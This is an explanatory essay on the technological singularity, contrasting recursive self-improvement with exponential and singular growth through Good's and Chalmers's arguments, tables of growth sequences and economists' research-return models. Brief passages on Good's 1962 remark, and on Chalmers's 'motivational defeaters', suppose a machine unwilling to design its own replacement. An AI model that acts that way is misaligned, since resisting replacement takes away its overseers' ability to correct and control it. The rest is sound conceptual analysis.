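# Recursive self-improvement, exponential growth and the definition of the technological singularity

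## Self-improvement, exponential growth and the word "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which technology, usually artificial intelligence, changes so fast or so deeply that human life cannot continue as before. Writers disagree about what the event would consist of, but most accounts include two ideas. One is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected this process to end in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. The other is exponential growth, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

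People often conflate recursive self-improvement with exponential growth and infer either one from the other. Whether a singularity requires either is a separate question.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) reasoned from the steady trend in computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He expected the new intelligences to then create even more intelligent ones, on an even shorter time scale. The hardware trend is relevant only to the first prediction, so the second needs a separate argument.

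In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from rising investment and threefold from more efficient algorithms. The product, rounded down, is tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or ten-billion-fold growth over a decade if the trends hold. They treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) separately, as something that could raise the growth rate further. Whether a forecaster should add that increase depends on what produced the trends. If AI systems already did part of the work, adding their whole contribution again counts some of it twice. If humans did all of it, leaving RSI out may make the forecast too low.

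### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself or a better successor, which then does the same. The definition sets no minimum for the AI's share of the work or the size of the gains. Toby Ord (2026) uses the term this broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He includes cases where AI does anything from a small part of the work to all of it, whether the system rewrites its own files or builds a new model from scratch. He also includes loops whose gains "quickly fizzle out".

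The improvement does not have to come from changes to code. Genewein and colleagues also describe loops in which one generation's output becomes training data for the next, and loops in which groups of AI agents specialise, save resources and reinvest them. They use "self" to mean that the process feeds back into itself, which implies nothing about whether the machine has a self.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a narrower definition of RSI, as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. This excludes a chess program that only gets better at chess, but it doesn't specify how much the capacity grows each time. Adding "ever faster" to the definition would make RSI accelerate by definition, and we would then have to find out whether any real system met it.

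Under the wide definition, RSI has begun. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that using AI speeds up their research. The paper treats the conditions for an explosion as a separate problem, and notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research.

### Four kinds of growth

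Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays fixed. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage rate rises without limit. Singular growth is faster still, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known example is the hyperbola.

The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows by roughly 10 percent a year on each path.

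| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.36 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.57 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.59 | no finite value |
| 20 | 3.00 | 6.73 | no value |

The hyperbolic column is 10 divided by the number of years left until year 10. With time measured in decades, it is the simplest case of a formula that the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Its first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit in before year 10. The exponential always takes 7.3 years to double.

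After two years the three columns are still within 0.05 of each other and would be indistinguishable in noisy data. Moravec remarked in an earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), that his singular curve might look exponential along part of its length. So a few years of data that fit an exponential do not show that the underlying process is exponential.

Super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, need not be singular, meaning that it need not reach infinity in a finite time. The two are easy to confuse because in the equation economists use most often, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord's counterexample is a measure of intelligence that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30, and so on. Its curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which gives about 148 times the starting value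 after ten months and about 485 million times after twenty. It eventually outgrows every exponential, but its value is finite on every date.

### "Accelerating" and "exponential" in ordinary speech

"Progress is accelerating" can mean that each year's gain is larger than the last, or that the percentage growth rate is rising. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense. In the table, the exponential gains 0.10 in the first year and 0.24 in the tenth, but both gains are 10 percent. The hyperbola accelerates in both senses, growing 11 percent in its first year and 100 percent in its ninth. Linear growth accelerates in neither sense, since its yearly gain stays constant while its percentage rate falls from 10 to about 5.

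The ambiguity weakens arguments about AI. Yearly steps get larger under plain exponential growth, with no change in the process behind it, so larger steps alone don't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. To support that claim, one would want at least a change in the growth rate and a reason to attribute it to AI rather than, say, a jump in spending.

Exponential growth can also be slow. An economy that grows 1 percent a year grows exponentially but takes seventy years to double. Progress can be fast without following an exponential or steeper curve. Ord points out that if AI only made research run ten times as quickly, the world would get a decade of human-paced progress every year, with the shape of the curve unchanged. For someone worried about whether institutions can keep up, that speedup may matter more than whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic.

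Whether growth in AI capability is linear or exponential also depends on how capability is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a growth curve has a singularity at the date when it goes to infinity. The hyperbola in the table has one at year 10. The technological singularity is a supposed event in history rather than a property of a model. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complained that the shared word leads critics to assume that the event must involve an actual infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical.

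Hardly anyone expects the infinity to occur. Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) derived one from a model in which machines join the computer-science workforce, but warned that such infinities usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes them literally. A curve with a singularity can still be a good model of growth until it breaks down, just as an exponential can describe a bacterial colony well until the food runs out.

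Writers now use "singularity" in two senses. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) reserves the word for growth that reaches infinity in finite time and excludes growth that is merely very fast. Genewein and colleagues list both senses in their glossary. They observe that people now commonly call the outcome of any rapid AI take-off "the Singularity", even when the growth is only exponential and has no mathematical singularity.

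### Three readings of "implies"

The claim that RSI implies exponential growth, or the reverse, can mean three things, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

On the strictest reading, A entails B, meaning that A cannot occur without B, so a single counterexample refutes the claim, however unusual it is. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a counterexample to the claim that RSI entails exponential growth. It trained on games against itself, and each better version produced better games for the next to learn from. It surpassed the best human players, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as a case where such a recursion levelled off through diminishing returns. A bank deposit at fixed interest is a counterexample to the reverse claim, that exponential growth entails RSI, because it grows exponentially without any machine designing anything.

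A causal claim says that A tends to bring about B under suitable conditions. It is weaker than a claim that A entails B, and it can hold despite occasional exceptions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* makes a causal claim when it presents RSI as the mechanism that drives an intelligence explosion, with the singularity as the hypothesised end state. An exception such as AlphaZero does not refute this claim, but evidence that the conditions fail in AI research would count against it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives one condition for the loop to amplify itself, which is that each gain in research ability must yield enough extra productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for RSI research, similarly warns that gains over a few generations "do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration".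 This denies that such gains entail acceleration, but whether they cause it remains to be measured.

The third reading concerns evidence. A is evidence for B if finding A should make a person more confident of B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing an exponential chart is 90 percent if AI is driving its own progress and 80 percent if human researchers are driving it. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the chart should then be only 53 percent confident that AI is driving its own progress. If the second figure were 10 percent instead of 80, they should be 90 percent confident. The strength of an exponential chart as evidence for RSI therefore depends almost entirely on how likely such a chart is without RSI.

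An effect can be evidence of its cause, as a rash is evidence of measles. A curve can likewise be evidence for RSI without contributing to it. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that singular growth is under way, though they do provide some evidence.

On the strict reading, RSI is sufficient for exponential growth if it guarantees that growth, and necessary if the growth cannot occur without it. AlphaZero is a counterexample to sufficiency, and the bank deposit is a counterexample to necessity. Neither example shows how often RSI and exponential growth will occur together in practice.

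Something can nearly always accompany a condition, or even be necessary for it in practice, without being part of its definition. Measles is defined by infection with the measles virus, so a patient without the rash can still have measles, although the rash nearly always appears. Similarly, a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly all fields) that ran on computer chips would need electricity, but electricity is not part of the definition of superintelligence. So if a definition of the singularity requires only superintelligence, recursive self-improvement is not part of it, though engineers might still discover that it is the only workable way to get there. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and thought that writers often conflate elements that probably, but not necessarily, occur in parallel.

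### Chronology

- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, reports a conversation with the mathematician about an approaching "singularity" in human history.
- 1965: Good on the intelligence explosion.
- 1985: Solomonoff on the time scale of AI.
- 1993: Vinge on the coming technological singularity.
- 1999: Moravec's first equations for Vinge's singularity.
- 2001 and 2005: Ray Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, then his book *The Singularity Is Near*.
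- 2007: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the rival schools of thought about the singularity.
- 2010: David Chalmers, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*.
- 2025: growth models by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland; *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*.
- 2026: a growth model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek; Ord in August, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* in September and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* in October.

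## Good's argument, step by step

Good fitted his argument for the intelligence explosion into one paragraph of his 1965 article. Laid out as steps, it goes like this:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
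4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 doesn't follow from the others. They establish only that one very good designer would exist, and an intelligence explosion requires a series of many such designers.

Good had made the same jump in two earlier papers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an explosion "will clearly occur". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined teaching a machine about its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. He defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition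 sets a minimum speed, which almost any growth curve could meet.

### From one better machine to the next

According to step 3, the machine could improve on human designs. It is less obvious that it could improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the reasoning in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If humans designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. It can design a machine better than that one, so it can design a machine better than itself.

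This step works only if humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine unaided. If earlier machines helped, it may already be better than anything humans could have designed alone, so being a better designer than humans does not guarantee that it can design a machine better than itself.

The second round has this problem in any case. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is better than any human design. The successor also surpasses human designers, but it might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Good's definition compares machines only with humans, so the argument also needs the premise that any machine more intelligent than its designer can design something more intelligent than itself.

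In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers reports an argument of the same form that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered him. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so, the argument goes, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests several ways this might fail. Perhaps nobody can train a superteacher. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the limits of the brain may make the gains shrink. Machine design may well differ from teaching in these respects, but that is a question of fact, which can't be settled from the form of Good's argument.

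Good's conclusion also requires that a machine does design a better one, while step 3 is only that it *could*. Good saw this difficulty in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That might overcome its reluctance, but it would not help if the machine ran short of electricity or a government switched it off.

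Good allowed that gains in machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that they would not. In a note, he considered whether a brain might become impossible to organise above a certain size, just as a business or a country can grow too large to organise, but he found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more plausible.

His optimism rested partly on a guess about costs. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the cost, and a baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms took only the last million of them. If he was right, improvement is cheap near the human level, though it could still become expensive further up.

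Finally, calling each machine "better" than the last only ranks them. Whether intelligence explodes also depends on how much better each machine is, which has to be measured on a numerical scale, and on how long each round lasts.

### Three sequences of gains

Suppose the machines do keep building better successors and such a scale exists. The first machine scores 1, and its successor scores 10 percent higher. The later rounds could go in at least three ways.

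In the first sequence, each round's percentage gain is half the previous one (10, 5, 2.5 and so on). Chalmers uses these figures to illustrate diminishing returns. In the second, round n brings a gain of 10/n percent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 and so on). In the third, every round brings a gain of 10 percent.

| Rounds completed | Gains halve | Gains shrink as 1/n | Constant 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
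| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.155 | 1.210 |
| 3 | 1.184 | 1.194 | 1.331 |
| 5 | 1.206 | 1.248 | 1.611 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 1.330 | 2.594 |
| 100 | 1.214 | 1.667 | 13,781 |
| 1,000 | 1.214 | 2.097 | about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

If the gain halves each round, the total improvement approaches a limit of about 21.4 percent. If the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the round number, intelligence grows without bound but ever more slowly. It takes about 620 rounds to double and more than 600,000 further rounds to double again. If the gain stays at 10 percent, intelligence grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and each doubling takes a little over seven rounds.

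If every gain is positive, intelligence grows without bound exactly when the percentage gains have no finite sum. The halving gains add up to 20 percent, or 21.4 percent with compounding. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite total, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

All three sequences are examples of recursive self-improvement (RSI) because every machine builds a better successor. So RSI can continue forever without producing exponential or even unbounded growth. The first two sequences are also identical for two rounds, so we cannot distinguish them using early data.

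The size of the first gain also matters. Under the 1/n rule, a first gain of 100 percent instead of 10 makes the score grow linearly, to 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. If the gains start at 500 percent and halve each round, the score passes 100 times its starting value in the fifth round and levels off at about 136 times. Chalmers mentions 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. By that threshold, a recursion that began at the human level could have diminishing returns from the start and still produce superintelligence.

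In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses a nuclear reactor to introduce the problem. Each neutron in a reactor produces an average of *k* new neutrons through fission. If *k* is above 1, the neutron count grows exponentially, and if it is below 1, each chain dies out. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, had a *k* of only 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence.

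In his example of *k* below 1, the "intelligence fizzle", an AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself and gets back only log(*w*). If it reinvests the return, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* = 100 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651. The process is still recursive, but the return barely changes after the second round.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

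Chalmers restated Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify a premise to reject. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then gives three premises:

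1. The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
2. The extension premise: once there is AI, AI+ will come soon after.
3. The amplification premise: once there is AI+, AI++ will come soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as a ban on the research or a machine's unwillingness to build its successor. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented an explosion.

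He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. By his 2012 reply he thought the evolutionary argument should have a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They pointed out that intelligent life might be extraordinarily rare even though it evolved here, since only planets where it evolved would have anyone to consider the question.

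The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. They can do this without help from the AI, so the step from AI to AI+ does not require recursion.

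Chalmers's amplification premise introduces the recursion. He calls the first AI+ AI₁, its human or machine creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. He then argues by mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every number by showing that each case leads to the next. If AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters it will create AIₙ₊₁, which exceeds it by at least δ. After enough rounds the gains add up to AI++. The induction supplies the rule that Good's argument lacked, and it applies even if other machines helped design the first AI+.

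If δ is a fixed number of points, the argument requires only linear growth per round, not exponential growth. Chalmers also considers defining δ as a ratio, which makes growth at least exponential per round. At 10 percent a round, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds.

The time limits are just as loose, so Chalmers's conclusion doesn't require a particular growth curve. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Forty-nine rounds of 10 percent improvement fit into thirty years if each takes just over seven months, so the rounds don't have to speed up. Linear growth could meet the same deadline. A machine that started at 1 and gained a tenth of a point per round would reach 100 after 990 rounds, which fit into thirty years at about eleven days each.

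The argument needs the deadline. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because IQ scores were already rising and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which would make people AI+ at best.

The induction alone doesn't establish when each step will happen. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each round should take less time than humans needed to build the first AI+. This is a reason to expect quick rounds, but it doesn't imply that each will be quicker than the last.

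### The proportionality thesis

The induction works only if more intelligent machines are also sufficiently better at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and defines it as the claim that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its creator can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its creator could design.

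The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, since each machine must exceed the last by at least δ. If the gains start at 10 percent and halve each time, δ is 10 percent, so the second gain of 5 percent is too small.

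Chalmers is right that McDermott's shrinking gains are not a counterexample to the reasoning, but his reply makes the premise harder to defend. The shrinking gains are now a reason to doubt that AIₙ will always create an AIₙ₊₁ that meets the definition. The definition also excludes the 1/n sequence, which grows without bound, so the proportionality thesis is stronger than unbounded growth requires.

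Chalmers weakens the thesis to make it easier to accept. It has to hold only for some type of system that humans can build and that can keep producing more systems of its own type. If 100 rounds are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis has to hold only for those 100 rounds, not forever.

He discusses three structural obstacles that could still make it fail. Human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, though he finds this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the top. Humans might also be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He considers the third obstacle, diminishing returns, perhaps the most serious.

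His main answer is that the gains may grow instead of shrinking. A 10 percent increase in intellectual ability could lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain much larger than 10 percent. His evidence is that small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences to what they design, as with Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

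This example is weak support for a claim about dozens of rounds, because it covers one round at most. Turing's computer did not design a better computer. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that returns are likely to diminish as the process continues, whatever they were at the start.

Chalmers also considers whether machines that improve by small steps might get stuck at a design that no small change would improve. He thinks this is less likely because designs can vary in so many ways, and because a designer can jump to a promising design that is very different from the current one. He argues that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He treats the speed explosion, in which faster machines design faster machines, as a logically separate process.

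On balance he finds the thesis plausible, and he thinks motivational defeaters are more likely than diminishing returns to prevent an explosion. But he says he has no knockdown argument. In his reply he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

### Scales of intelligence

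The proportionality thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, the sequence of constant 10 percent gains becomes linear, like chess progress on the Elo scale, so each gain is a smaller percentage than the last. Chalmers therefore limits the argument to scales that match ordinary judgements of intelligence closely enough for "far beyond human" to keep its usual meaning.

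He also gives a version that doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. It starts from a capacity that amplifies itself, which programming ability might do if better programmers can write systems that program even better than they do. It also requires a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. If programming ability explodes and the link holds, reasoning ability explodes too.

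The link between programming ability and reasoning ability can be loose, as long as a large enough rise in programming ability can bring reasoning ability to any given level. Suppose reasoning ability rises by one point each time programming ability doubles. Then exponential growth in programming ability produces only linear growth in reasoning ability. So the abilities that matter to people may not grow exponentially, even if the recursive self-improvement is exponential.

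### From rounds to years

If we also assume that each machine can and does design a better one, Good's recursion gives a sequence of increasingly capable machines. Plotting their capability over time requires knowing how large each gain is and how long each round takes, and the recursion determines neither.

The constant 10 percent sequence grows exponentially per round. But if the first round takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 years, and intelligence grows only 2.6-fold in that time. The 1/n sequence needed about 620 rounds to double. If its rounds shorten at the same rate as its gains, lasting a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, intelligence grows by a little over 10 percent a year, which is very nearly exponential, for as long as the rounds can keep getting shorter. After ten years, the machines would have gone through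 more than 12,000 rounds, and intelligence would have grown 2.7-fold.

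## How returns to research set the shape of growth

A feedback loop between AI and AI research, in the words of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), "supplies no growth law by itself". To draw a curve, we also need to know how much faster progress becomes as the technology improves. Economists often describe this with the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a constant that sets the starting speed, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 0, technology improves at the same rate however advanced it already is. If p is 1, twice the technology means twice the rate, and if p is 1.5, it means 2.8 times the rate.

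In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, so every path starts at the same speed.

| p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 2.39 | 7.9 | linear |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 2.87 | 19.9 | quadratic |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1,024 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 2.34 | 10.62 | no value | infinite after 2.9 years |

The paths differ in how long each doubling takes. At p = 1, every doubling takes a year. At p = 0.5, the first takes 1.2 years and each later one takes 41 percent longer than the one before. At p = 1.5, the first takes about ten months and each later one takes 29 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur within 2.9 years. Any p above 1 gives singular growth, which reaches infinity after 1/(k(p − 1)) years.

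### Where the exponent comes from

Several models of AI research borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Ord shows how it leads to a value of p:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, measures how well parallel effort adds up. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

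The parameter β, which is above 0, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is therefore 1 − β, which is below 1, so they cannot sustain even exponential growth.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C, and that A measures how efficiently they run. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

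dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

With λ = 1, the four exponents in the table correspond to β = 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. In all four cases AI does all the research and every improvement adds AI researchers. The same self-improving loop can therefore produce linear, quadratic, exponential or singular growth, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

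Many papers use the returns ratio r = λ/β instead of p. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ > β. The notation can be confusing because Ord writes r for the exponent, while Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write r for the ratio. The ratio and the exponent are equal at the threshold but generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2 but p is only 1.1, and at the table's value of k, growth reaches infinity after 14.4 years instead of 2.9.

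The ratio r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research quadruples the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.5, the number of researchers grows by only 41 percent, so the next doubling takes longer.

The step L = C × A assumes that running more copies of an AI is as good as hiring more researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, make a similar assumption by default. A commenter on their draft objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training, while AI copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of Ava, an imagined talented engineer, could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to take less and less talented people. The commenter responded that a company staffed entirely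 by Avas would share all her blind spots.

In Jones's equation, a workforce of Avas with the same blind spots would have a low λ. At β = 0.5, growth is singular if λ is 0.6 and slower than exponential if λ is 0.4, so a modest disagreement about how much extra copies add to research can determine whether the model has a singularity.

The value of β is uncertain too. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* warns against relying too heavily on models like Jones's. Research on a single product may need ever more effort, but entrepreneurs can replace that product with a new one that has more room for improvement. A β measured on one product could therefore be too high for research as a whole.

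Ord also points out that this derivation describes an increase in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Exponential growth as a knife-edge

Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, so λ must equal β. Economists call this a knife-edge case. Since λ depends on how well researchers work in parallel and β on how many good ideas remain, there is no obvious reason for them to be equal. So in this model, a self-improving loop on fixed hardware would probably not grow exactly exponentially.

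Growth could still be very close to exponential if p is near 1. After ten years at the table's value of k, A reaches 814 if p is 0.99, 1,024 if p is 1, and 1,317 if p is 1.01. At p = 1.01, A becomes infinite after 144 years, and its percentage growth rate doubles only after A has grown about 10³⁰-fold.

Exponential growth also doesn't require the knife-edge case, where λ equals β, if something outside the loop grows steadily. Jones attributed the exponential rise of technology to an exponentially growing population, which supplied more researchers. If the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year and r is 0.5, technology growth settles at 2 percent a year. If technology grows faster than that, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the added researchers can make up for, and growth slows back down. Steady growth in research effort therefore normally leads to steady exponential growth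 in technology.

### Several loops at once

AI can improve software, improve chips, or earn money to buy more chips. Each of these can create a feedback loop, and the loops can reinforce each other. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency. If doubling the total research done brings 0.6 doublings of each, the number of researchers doubles 1.2 times. Either loop alone would have r = 0.6 and slow down, but together they have r = 1.2 and produce singular growth.

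*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a network of this kind, in which advances in one research sector help other sectors and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation with values chosen to match recent AI progress. When AI did all the software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reached a mathematical singularity within six years.

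An r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but the wider loops depend on more than AI research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself. Automating research would speed up this transformation but "may not produce it in isolation".

### Between exponential and singular growth

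The equation dA/dt = kA^p cannot produce super-exponential growth that stays finite at any given time. Trammell and Korinek call such growth a "Type I" explosion, and they call growth that reaches infinity in finite time a "Type II" explosion.

To separate them, replace kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. At speed f(A), a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the steps from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

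t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at that time. If it is infinite, A is finite at all times.

The test is whether the doubling times of A add up to a finite total. They do if each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last. If the nth doubling takes 1/n years, the doubling times also shrink toward zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so A never reaches infinity. This is approximately what happens when f(A) = A log A.

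Moravec solved several equations of this type in his 2003 note. Starting from x = 1, he found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives x = e^(e^t − 1), a double exponential. It reaches 5.6 at t = 1, 595 at t = 2 and 194 million at t = 3, but remains finite at every t. He also solved dx/dt = x(1 + log x)², which gives x = e^(t/(1−t)) and goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

He also tried powers of x slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1, the singularity occurs at t = 10, and with 1.01 it occurs at t = 100. It moves later as the power approaches 1, but it "never actually goes away".

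According to Ord, Kurzweil argued in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that A log A was more plausible than a power of A above 1, because it avoids the infinity. He explained his reasoning in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. He begins with a loop in which knowledge of how to build computers increases computing power, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives p = 1 and exponential growth.

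He then adds a network effect. He reasons that if the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He estimates that the value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the total value is proportional to n log n. Applying this to knowledge, W, gives dW/dt = W + W log W, which is Moravec's equation for the double exponential.

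Kurzweil also derives a double exponential without the network effect, by assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially. In that version the growth rate rises because more money comes from outside the loop, so a rising growth rate does not show that knowledge has increasing returns.

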